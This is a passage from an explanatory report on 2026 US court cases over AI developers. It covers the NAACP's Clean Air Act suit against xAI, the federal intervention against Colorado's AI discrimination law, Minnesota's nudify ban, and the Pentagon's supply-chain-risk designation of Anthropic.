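In one of those orders, Stein struck out an academic paper on dilution and an expert report based on it. OpenAI had asked him to exclude them and the publishers did not object, so the order was not a victory for the department's argument.

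The latest order gave the news plaintiffs until 25 November to seek summary judgment against OpenAI on grounding and outputs, with OpenAI's answer due on 11 December and any reply on 18 December. Stein could decide the training question separately, but if he wants to consider all the stages together, he will not have the full arguments before 18 December.

The result alone will be weak evidence of the government's influence. Suppose developers win on training 65% of the time without the government's help, which is roughly their 2025 record, and 75% of the time with it. Someone who was 50% confident that such filings help should then become only about 54% confident if OpenAI wins, and about 42% confident if it loses.

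Stein's reasons will be more useful evidence of the government's influence. OpenAI and its other supporters make most of the same arguments about transformation and dilution, so accepting those would not show that the government persuaded him. The government's filing is more distinctive in its arguments about national security and its claim that licence fees would entrench the largest AI companies. If he relies on either of these, the department probably affected his reasoning, even if OpenAI would have won anyway.

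## Can the government end a private lawsuit against an AI developer?

In the OpenAI case, the government only gave the judge its opinion. In Mississippi, it tried to end a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the plaintiffs' objections. Judge Debra Brown ruled in October 2026 that the government has no power to do this, and four days later the government asked her to declare that it has that power.

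*NAACP v. X.AI Corp.* concerns the gas turbines that power one of xAI's data centres. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce pollution rules in court. Lawyers call these cases citizen suits.

### Why citizens can sue polluters

Congress added citizen suits to the Clean Air Act in 1970. A citizen can sue a company for exceeding an emission limit or lacking a required permit, and can sue the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for neglecting a duty the Act imposes. A judge can order a polluter to comply, fine it, or both. The citizen gets none of the fine, which goes to the US Treasury except for up to $100,000 that can pay for projects to improve public health or the environment.

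Congress also protected the regulators' role. A citizen must usually give the EPA, the state and the company 60 days' notice before suing. If the EPA or the state files its own case and pursues it diligently, the citizen cannot sue. The citizen must also send the government a copy of the complaint, and the EPA Administrator may join the case at any time.

Sometimes notice of a planned private lawsuit is enough to prompt the government to sue first. Earthjustice's *Why Trump Is Going After Your Right to Take Polluters to Court* describes a Texas group that gave notice in 2025, under a similar provision of the Clean Water Act, that it would sue over plastic pollution near the town of Seadrift. The state then investigated and filed its own suit before the group did.

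In other cases, regulators lack the money or the will to act, and a citizen suit is the only enforcement. This happened in Mississippi, where neither the state nor the EPA sued xAI.

### The turbines in Southaven

xAI's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, and its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed turbines there between August and December 2025 without permits. It counted at least 27 by April and says that they could release some 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice is a non-profit law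 firm that represents the NAACP in the case.

xAI had a reason to think it was within the law. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines needed no air permits, because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than twelve months. The regulator therefore considered them both mobile and temporary.

The NAACP wants the judge to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One violation lasting the six months after the suit was filed would cost at most $22.8 million, about 0.1% of the $20 billion that the data centre cost. An order to stop the turbines is the bigger threat to xAI, although the fines could also become large if the judge counted each turbine as a separate violation.

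The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) gives most of the dates in this table:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 February | The NAACP gives notice that it intends to sue |
| 14 April | It files the suit |
| 6 May | It asks for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines during the case |
| 15 June | The government asks to join the case and dismiss it |
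| About 8 July | The government adds the EPA Administrator to its request |
| August | Brown tells the parties by telephone that she intends to refuse dismissal |
| 18 September | The government appeals, although Brown has issued no written order |
| October | The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Mississippi, refuses to pause the case |
| 19 October | Brown lets the Administrator join but refuses to dismiss the suit |
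| 23 October | The government files a claim against the NAACP |
| 30 October | Brown refuses xAI's own request to dismiss the suit |

### The government's argument

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI as a plaintiff and then to drop the case. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, a commentary from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, says the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to seek the suit's dismissal.

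The argument had four steps:

1. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to join any citizen suit, and someone who joins by right has the same standing as an original party.
2. Under the federal rules, a plaintiff can drop a case without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer or asks for summary judgment. xAI had done neither.
3. A plaintiff can normally drop only its own claims. But the government can also drop the NAACP's, because Congress made the government the main enforcer of the Act and gave citizens only a supporting role.
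4. Any other reading would raise serious doubts under Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the President, and judges should avoid such readings if they can.

The argument depends mostly on the third step. The department supported it with *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a water pollution case in which the Supreme Court described a hypothetical where the EPA orders a polluter to clean up and agrees not to seek fines in return. If a citizen could then sue for the fines, the Court reasoned, the EPA would lose much of its freedom to decide how to enforce the law. The department argued that the NAACP's suit intrudes even more on the government's enforcement decisions, because the government wanted neither a penalty nor a shutdown.

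The comparison has a weakness because the EPA had acted against the polluter in the Court's example but had brought no enforcement case in Southaven. The department replied that a considered decision to leave a company alone is also a way of exercising its responsibility. It pointed out that Mississippi agreed and that Governor Tate Reeves had written that a shutdown would disrupt the state's economy.

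For its constitutional argument, the department relied on *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000). The majority held that fines paid to the Treasury can help the people who sue by deterring further pollution. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected in dissent that laws allowing these suits turn a private group into "a self-appointed mini-EPA". The department accepted that *Laidlaw* binds a district judge, but reserved the right to argue in a higher court that Scalia was correct.

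Citizen suits raise a democratic concern because voters can remove a President who lets polluters go free, but not a private plaintiff such as the NAACP. Such a suit could close a plant that both the elected President and governor want to keep open. However, an elected Congress passed the law that allows these suits, and a President signed it.

### The military's use of Grok

The department also filed a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, about Grok, xAI's family of AI models. He called its continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok is one of only three leading commercial models suitable for critical work on the military's classified networks, and that it had helped US forces fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss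 NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) connects this work to the conflict with Iran.

The declaration is strong evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that the military needs these turbines. In the passages the department quoted, Stanley warned of severe effects if a shortage of energy or computing power prevented the military from using and upgrading Grok. Stanley does not say in those passages how much of the military's Grok runs on power from Southaven, or whether other data centres could take over. The NAACP also wants the turbines stopped only until xAI gets permits, and Lin reports that xAI already has permits for permanent turbines, though those turbines have been delayed.

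Critics also suspected a political favour to Musk. *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit* (Daly and Condon, 2026) notes that he was the largest donor to Trump's presidential campaign and later led the administration's cost-cutting programme. Nobody has shown that these ties caused the filing, and the administration's policy of promoting AI would be enough to explain it.

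### The plaintiffs' argument

The NAACP first objected that the June motion came from the United States, while the Act gives the right to join a citizen suit to the EPA Administrator. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) reports that the government then corrected this apparent mistake by adding the Administrator, Lee Zeldin.

The NAACP mainly argued that the Act gives the government no power to dismiss a citizen's suit. Under the Act, the government can stop a citizen only by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently. That condition would be pointless if the government could end any suit it disliked.

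Both sides discussed *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let the government dismiss a private suit over the objection of the person who brought it. That suit was under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue for fraud against the government and keep part of any money recovered. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a law firm's summary, reports that the plaintiffs called *Polansky* irrelevant because the False Claims Act and the Clean Air Act have materially different wording.

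The False Claims Act lets a private person sue in the government's name, and it expressly allows the government to dismiss the suit over that person's objections. Congress knew how to write such a power, and the Clean Air Act doesn't contain one.

### Brown's ruling on the government

Brown, an Obama appointee, agreed on 19 October that the Administrator could join. But she found that joining a case does not give the government the right to end it. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) quotes her as finding no "fairly possible" reading of the Act that would let the United States dismiss a citizen suit on its own.

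Because of that phrase, the fourth step of the department's argument fails. Judges can choose a reading that avoids a constitutional problem only if the words can reasonably support it. Brown had found that they couldn't, so the constitutional doubts could not change the result. She added that she did not share those doubts.

She also rejected the idea that the EPA's leading role gives the government control of every case under the Act. According to Lin, she wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law "for whatever reason".

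In 1990 Congress rejected an amendment that would have let the Administrator take over a citizen's claim for fines and end it. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that Brown thought this rejection, which seemed to help the NAACP, showed at most that some members of that Congress believed the Administrator did not already have that power.

Brown called the national security evidence irrelevant to the motion. This followed from the government's own position, since the department had told her that its reasons should not affect whether she dismissed the case and that judges cannot review them. Whether the government had the power to end the case did not depend on its reasons, so she never had to decide whether Stanley was right about Grok.

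The evidence could still matter when the judge rules on the injunction, because she must then consider the public interest. Similar declarations from defence officials probably helped Qualcomm get an order suspended in 2019.

### Brown's ruling on xAI

xAI had filed its own motion, arguing that its turbines were mobile and so exempt from permits, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. Brown rejected all three arguments on 30 October.

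Her ruling on permits is the most damaging for xAI. She accepted that the state regulator had told the company its view, but held that the view did not bind her. Mississippi's air plan adopts federal definitions, under which the plant is not a mobile source. xAI has lost the exemption it mainly relied on, though it may still have other defences and Brown has not yet found that it broke the law.

On the constitutional question, she held that people who bring citizen suits sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she also rejected an argument based on the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits Congress's ability to give government power to private parties.

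Her reasoning about executive power fits *Laidlaw*, which treated fines paid to the Treasury as a remedy for the person suing. If the Supreme Court overruled that part of *Laidlaw*, much of her answer would lose its support, at least for suits that seek fines.

### The claim against the NAACP and the appeal

Brown had given the government until 23 October to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part in the case. The government responded with a claim against the NAACP, seeking only legal costs and a declaration that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". Brown had rejected almost the same argument that Monday, so the claim is unlikely to persuade her, but it may get the government a ruling it can appeal.

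The government made its first appeal too early, treating Brown's delay in ruling as a refusal. She wrote that her August telephone remarks were not a ruling, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause the case because she had not yet decided the question. No decision on the appeal itself had been reported by early November. By 24 October, Brown had not ruled on the injunction the NAACP had requested more than five months earlier.

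The dispute may return to the Fifth Circuit soonest through a ruling on the injunction, which can be appealed before the case ends. If Brown orders xAI to stop the turbines, the government and xAI could both appeal and would probably argue again that the suit should not be allowed to proceed.

The government's argument would have a better chance in the Fifth Circuit. In a 2024 case about ExxonMobil's pollution in Texas, eight of the court's judges, including Edith Jones, worried that citizen suits could usurp the executive's role. Jones wrote that the Clean Air Act allows them "only with the consent of governing authorities", which is very close to what the government now argues. Seven other judges saw no constitutional problem, but one of their three reasons was that the government supported that suit, whereas it opposes this one.

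Those opinions did not decide whether the government can dismiss a suit, and judges with constitutional doubts may still find that the Act's wording does not give it that power. But the split makes the appeal much closer than Brown's firm language suggests.

Meanwhile, xAI has kept its turbines running. Plaintiffs' groups counted at least 59 in June, according to E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*, and Lin reported 69 in October. In July the state regulator allowed some of them to stay for five more months. The government may have contributed to the delay, since Brown set the timetable in May after the government told her it might join. But she might have taken as long anyway, because xAI's own motion also raised difficult questions.

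### What a government win would change

A win on appeal would affect cases well beyond xAI's, but how many would depend on the grounds. If the court held only that the Clean Air Act lets the government dismiss citizen suits, Congress could change that by amending the Act. The ruling would bind federal courts in Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas. It would also influence cases under the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and the main hazardous waste laws, which have similar provisions. The Justice Department says that rulings on those laws are a guide to interpreting the Clean Air Act.

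If the court held that Article II requires the executive to have the power to dismiss citizen suits, Congress could not remove that power by rewriting the statute. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the theory a potentially powerful new tool for limiting these suits. An administration could use it to protect companies it favoured by dismissing the suits against them, while letting suits against companies it disliked go ahead. A company facing a suit would have good reason to lobby the Justice Department before preparing a defence.

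Richard Lazarus, an environmental law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the Supreme Court is closer to Scalia's views now than when Scalia sat on it. He sees lawyers hurrying back with arguments that once won only Scalia's dissenting vote.

Even a complete win for the government would not affect many lawsuits against AI developers. A citizen could still sue the EPA for failing to do its duty, because the Administrator can join a suit only if the EPA is not already a party. A citizen who sought only an order to comply, not fines, would also have a stronger answer to the constitutional argument, which is mostly about fines paid to the Treasury. The government would probably argue that its power to dismiss covers those suits too.

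The department also conceded that private suits over a person's own losses, such as discrimination and antitrust claims, generally raise no Article II problem. Copyright claims are also suits of this kind, so the theory would not let the government end the New York Times's case against OpenAI. The government can still only try to persuade the judge in that case.

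## What happens to a state AI law when the government joins the challenge to it?

In Mississippi, Judge Brown refused to let the government stop a private group from enforcing the Clean Air Act against xAI. In Colorado, xAI challenged a state law on discrimination by AI systems, and the government joined on its side. Within weeks, the state agreed not to enforce the law and its legislature replaced it. No judge ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

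### The executive order and the task force

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it he argued that fifty different sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states make developers build ideological bias into their models. Colorado's was the only state law he singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). He warned in the order that the Colorado law "may even force AI models to produce false results".

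A President cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Trump instead told several officials to put pressure on the states:

- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026, and to deny the states that passed them some of their remaining federal broadband money.
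- Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws.
- Two independent regulators, the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC, were to look for ways in which federal rules could override state ones.

The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026. Under her memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), it includes representatives of the Civil Division and the Solicitor General's office, among others. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department has since created a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

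The order names two specific grounds for challenging a state law and adds a catch-all. The first is that the law interferes with trade between states, which the Constitution puts under Congress's control. A developer could argue that it cannot build one model for Colorado and another for everyone else. But the Supreme Court made this argument harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though almost all of that pork came from other states.

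The other specific ground is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Its weakness is that Congress has passed no general AI law that a state law could conflict with, and a President's policy does not override state law by itself. New federal rules could partly fill this gap if regulators have the authority to make them.

The catch-all covers any law that is "otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment". The department's claim in Colorado belongs here.

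### The case against Colorado's law

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 and later set it to take effect on 30 June 2026. The law required AI developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and student admissions. It exempted systems meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

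xAI sued Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, on 9 April 2026. Its six constitutional claims included one that the law would make it build Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice into its models. The government asked to join on 24 April, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, a summary and docket of the case, quotes the order that let the government join. The order relies on the government's right to join equal protection cases under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which left little room to keep it out. xAI had made an equal protection claim, and Weiser did not object. A claim about interstate commerce would not have given the government this right, which may be one reason it chose equal protection over the grounds Trump had named.

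The Justice Department's April filing was a motion to intervene, according to the department's release, and the docket contains its complaint as a party. Some summaries call the filing a statement of interest.

The complaint challenged the law's duty to prevent discrimination. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of white applicants and 55% of black applicants, although nobody designed it to consider race. The department argued that a bank worried about liability would adjust its model by race until the gap closed, so the state would in effect be making the bank treat applicants differently by race. Courts allow a state to require that only for a very strong reason.

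Colorado could have replied that the bank only needs to take reasonable care, for instance by removing a misleading input such as an applicant's postcode. Federal employment law has also covered unintentional discrimination for decades, so a ruling for the department could have threatened parts of that law.

Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, a law firm's summary, describes the department's separate argument that the exemption authorised deliberate differences in treatment without the justification the Constitution requires. This was probably the stronger argument, because the exemption explicitly favoured one kind of discrimination over another. But a judge who accepted the argument might have struck out the exemption and kept the rest of the law.

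### The agreement not to enforce it

On the day the government joined, all three parties asked the court to pause the case. They pointed to the possibility that legislators would change the law before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. His order had three main parts:

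1. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
2. xAI must make that request within 28 days after the state finishes writing rules to implement the law.
3. The same terms apply to any replacement that the legislature passed in that session.

Chung did not assess whether the law was constitutional. He wrote that the pause would save the parties money, serve the public interest, and harm no one outside the case. The last point is debatable because the law was meant to protect job applicants and borrowers, and nobody in the case represented them.

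It is unclear how many companies the order protects. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes a promise not to enforce the law against xAI, but the order's wording is not limited to xAI. If the order covers every company, xAI got more by agreement than it would probably have won in a contested hearing, because the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that injunctions should generally go no further than the plaintiffs need.

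### What replaced it

The legislature passed SB 26-189 soon afterwards, and Governor Jared Polis signed it. The table compares the two laws. The new law's requirements come from Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, and its grace period comes from McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*.

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, and explain its role if the decision goes against them |
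| What people can do | Not at issue in the lawsuit | Ask how to correct wrong personal data used in the decision |
| Grace period | Not at issue in the lawsuit | For three years, companies get 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the state can act |
| Start | Never took effect | 1 January 2027 |

According to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, SB 26-189 removed many of the provisions at issue in the lawsuit and may make some or all of the claims moot, leaving no live dispute for a court to decide. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed law.

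The lawsuit is still open. The only later activity in the Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, is a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI has not yet asked for an injunction because the state has not finished its rules. The state published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

If the state adopts its rules for SB 26-189 on 31 December, xAI's request will be due by 28 January 2027. If the judge then takes two months to rule, the protected period will last until about 11 April, so the state could never penalise violations from the law's first three months. The US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least twelve months to comply after the state publishes final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), which suggests that other businesses aren't relying on the court's order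 to protect them.

McDermott expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. Their equal protection claim would be weaker this time, because a duty to notify people does not obviously push a bank to treat applicants differently by race. The First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies publish information, would be a more natural basis.

### A result that no success rate records

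SB 24-205 never took effect, which is what the government wanted. But the Clearinghouse lists no winner, and a count of court rulings, such as the New York Times tally, would include only one order from this case, a scheduling order that all parties had requested.

A success rate based only on court rulings could miss laws that change before a judge rules. In a hypothetical example, the government joins challenges to ten state laws. Four legislatures rewrite their laws before a ruling, and the government's side wins three of the other six cases. Its success rate is 50%, although seven of the ten laws have lost in court or been rewritten. But if three of the four legislatures would have rewritten their laws anyway, crediting the government with all seven would overstate its influence.

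A state is probably more likely to give way before a ruling if its law is weak or its officials dislike it, so the cases that reach a ruling will tend to be those in which the state is confident. The government's success rate in court could then look poor even if its threats often worked.

Colorado was also unusually easy to settle with. The Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, notes that only Weiser could enforce SB 24-205, so his agreement was enough to suspend it. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, lets citizens sue when regulators won't, so the NAACP's case against xAI continues even though the state and federal governments oppose it.

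### How much did the government cause?

Colorado's leaders wanted to change the law months before the government joined the case. Weiser called it "really problematic" in August 2025 and complained that a year of work had failed to fix it. Polis called a special session of the legislature, but it only postponed the law's start date. On 17 March 2026 his working group published a draft that would repeal and replace the law. xAI sued 23 days later, and the government joined the case 15 days after that.

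The agreement to pause enforcement did not depend on the government either. The docket shows that xAI and Weiser filed their own joint request on 24 April, before the government filed the version that the court granted. They may have known while negotiating that the government was about to join, but they had reasons to agree regardless. xAI wanted the law stopped, and Weiser avoided the cost of defending a law that he expected legislators to replace.

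The best evidence of federal influence comes from earlier events. Trump's December 2025 order singled out Colorado three months before the working group's draft, and the National Law Review attributes the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from his administration. The legislature twice failed to rewrite the law before the order and succeeded after it. But the law's approaching start date gave legislators a strong reason to act in spring 2026 even without federal pressure.

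Polis needed little persuading because, according to EPIC, he had supported a Republican proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Weiser had opposed the ban, so his objection was to this law and not to state regulation in general.

The legislature would therefore probably have replaced SB 24-205 even if the government had stayed out of the lawsuit. The intervention may have made the bill easier to pass or its terms more generous to business, but nobody has shown that it did. Threats alone do not seem to have deterred other states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after the order, that states were increasingly regulating AI.

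### Minnesota defends its law

Minnesota is a useful comparison because its officials did want to keep their law. The law bans AI tools that let users create realistic nude images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs, and sets penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech.

This time the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, on 18 August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued the law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The department took no side on whether the judge should block the law. It may have been cautious because Minnesota says it passed the law partly to combat child sexual abuse material. Trump's order asks officials to draft a bill that would override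 state AI laws but spare child safety laws, though the order doesn't protect those laws from lawsuits.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's record of the case, he relied mainly on the fact that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing. He also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, and Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. He did not discuss whether the law was constitutional, and the government's arguments about the law's reach could not have made up for xAI's delay.

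xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, put the law on hold during the case, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). A count of rulings would probably record one loss and one win for the side that the government favoured. Neither is good evidence of its influence, because its filing took no position on the injunction that both courts were deciding.

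The Justice Department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their AI laws, or to have joined anyone else's challenge to them. Its only known court challenges to state AI laws in the first year after Trump's order are its intervention in Colorado and its statement of interest in Minnesota.

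## How do courts rule when the government is the technology company's opponent?

Judges usually give extra weight to the government's judgment that a technology company threatens national security, and the government usually wins. But in 2026, courts split over its ban on Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models. A judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its opinions. Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington upheld part of the ban under a different statute.

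### What war does to court rulings

Lawyers have long debated whether courts defer to the government in wartime. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005) ran the first large statistical test in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*. They examined the civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided over about sixty years, starting in the Second World War, to see whether people claiming a right were less likely to win while the country was at war.

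The justices also changed over that time. The Court was quite liberal in the early years of the Vietnam War, for example, so rights claimants could have won often despite the war. The researchers therefore matched wartime cases with peacetime cases that had similar features, such as the Court's political balance, the subject of the dispute and the lower court's ruling.

Claimants were substantially less likely to win in wartime, but only in cases unrelated to the war. A burglar challenging a police search, for instance, had a worse chance than in peacetime. The researchers found no effect in cases about the war itself, but they may have missed one because the Court decided few such cases.

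To explain this surprising result, they conjectured that in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress and the President have acted together. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not given him that power. If the conjecture is right, the government's chances in a security case depend more on what Congress has authorised than on how serious the danger is.

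*Judging National Security Post-9/11* (Sunstein, 2009) found that after the September 2001 attacks, federal appeals courts ruled against the government in only about 15% of national security cases. Republican and Democratic appointees disagreed about as much in these cases as they do in other fields. The government's 85% success rate is much higher than its rate of about half in appeals courts in 2025. Deference may not explain the whole gap, because the two figures come from different periods and kinds of dispute.

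### TikTok v. Garland

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government defended a law that Congress passed in April 2024. The law barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it by 19 January 2025. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, and some of those users argued that the law violated the First Amendment.

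The government gave two reasons for the law:

1. China could collect sensitive data about Americans through TikTok, such as their locations and contacts, because Chinese law requires companies to help its intelligence services.
2. China could secretly change which videos TikTok recommends in order to influence Americans.

The government admitted that it had no specific evidence of China manipulating what Americans saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 without dissent, relying only on the goal of protecting data. It concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so it did not need to decide whether preventing manipulation was also a good enough reason.

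This choice made the case easier for the government. A law meant to control which opinions people see normally has to pass the strictest First Amendment test. A law meant to protect data faces a more lenient test, under which the government needs an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

The justices gave substantial respect to the government's judgment about foreign threats. They required only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence that China might take the data, not proof that it already had. But they did not consider the classified evidence the government had filed, which TikTok's lawyers could not see, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was glad they had not.

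On 20 January, his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the pause several times while his administration arranged a sale. The Court had accepted a prediction of danger that Trump did not treat as urgent.

### The quarrel over Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the government began as a contract negotiation. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

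Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms banned two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons alone, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI could analyse so much data about ordinary people. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

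The dates below come from Judge Lin's order and from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary and docket of the Washington case.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announces that no military contractor may do any business with the company |
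| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and files a separate petition in Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Lin blocks the measures with a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the designation before it |
| 19 May | The D.C. Circuit hears argument |
| 27 August | Judge Lin gives Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims |
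| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the government, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

At the February meeting, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that would let him force Anthropic to supply Claude without the company's limits. He was therefore considering treating Anthropic either as essential to national security or as a danger to it.

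### Why there were two cases

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let officials exclude a risky supplier. They define the risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might do the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
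| Where a company can challenge the decision | District court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

The Pentagon's instructions for the older law's predecessor described the threat as coming from foreign spies, terrorists or "other hostile elements". The 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is worded more broadly. Congress sent challenges under it to a single appeals court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases about one decision.

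### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. In California, a company claiming retaliation must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action. The government must then show that it would have done the same without the speech.

She relied partly on the government's own statements for the first step. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The formal justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

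For the second step, the government needed a security reason that did not depend on the speech. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. The government's lawyers largely backed away from Michael's claim, conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are hard to inspect, and were left arguing that the government could not trust Anthropic.

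The Pentagon's behaviour also made its fear hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. Weeks later, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if its real complaint had been about speech. Judge Lin thought the negotiations showed that the government was willing to make a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic in public. Both readings fit the emails, but the government had the burden at this step, so the ambiguity counted against it.

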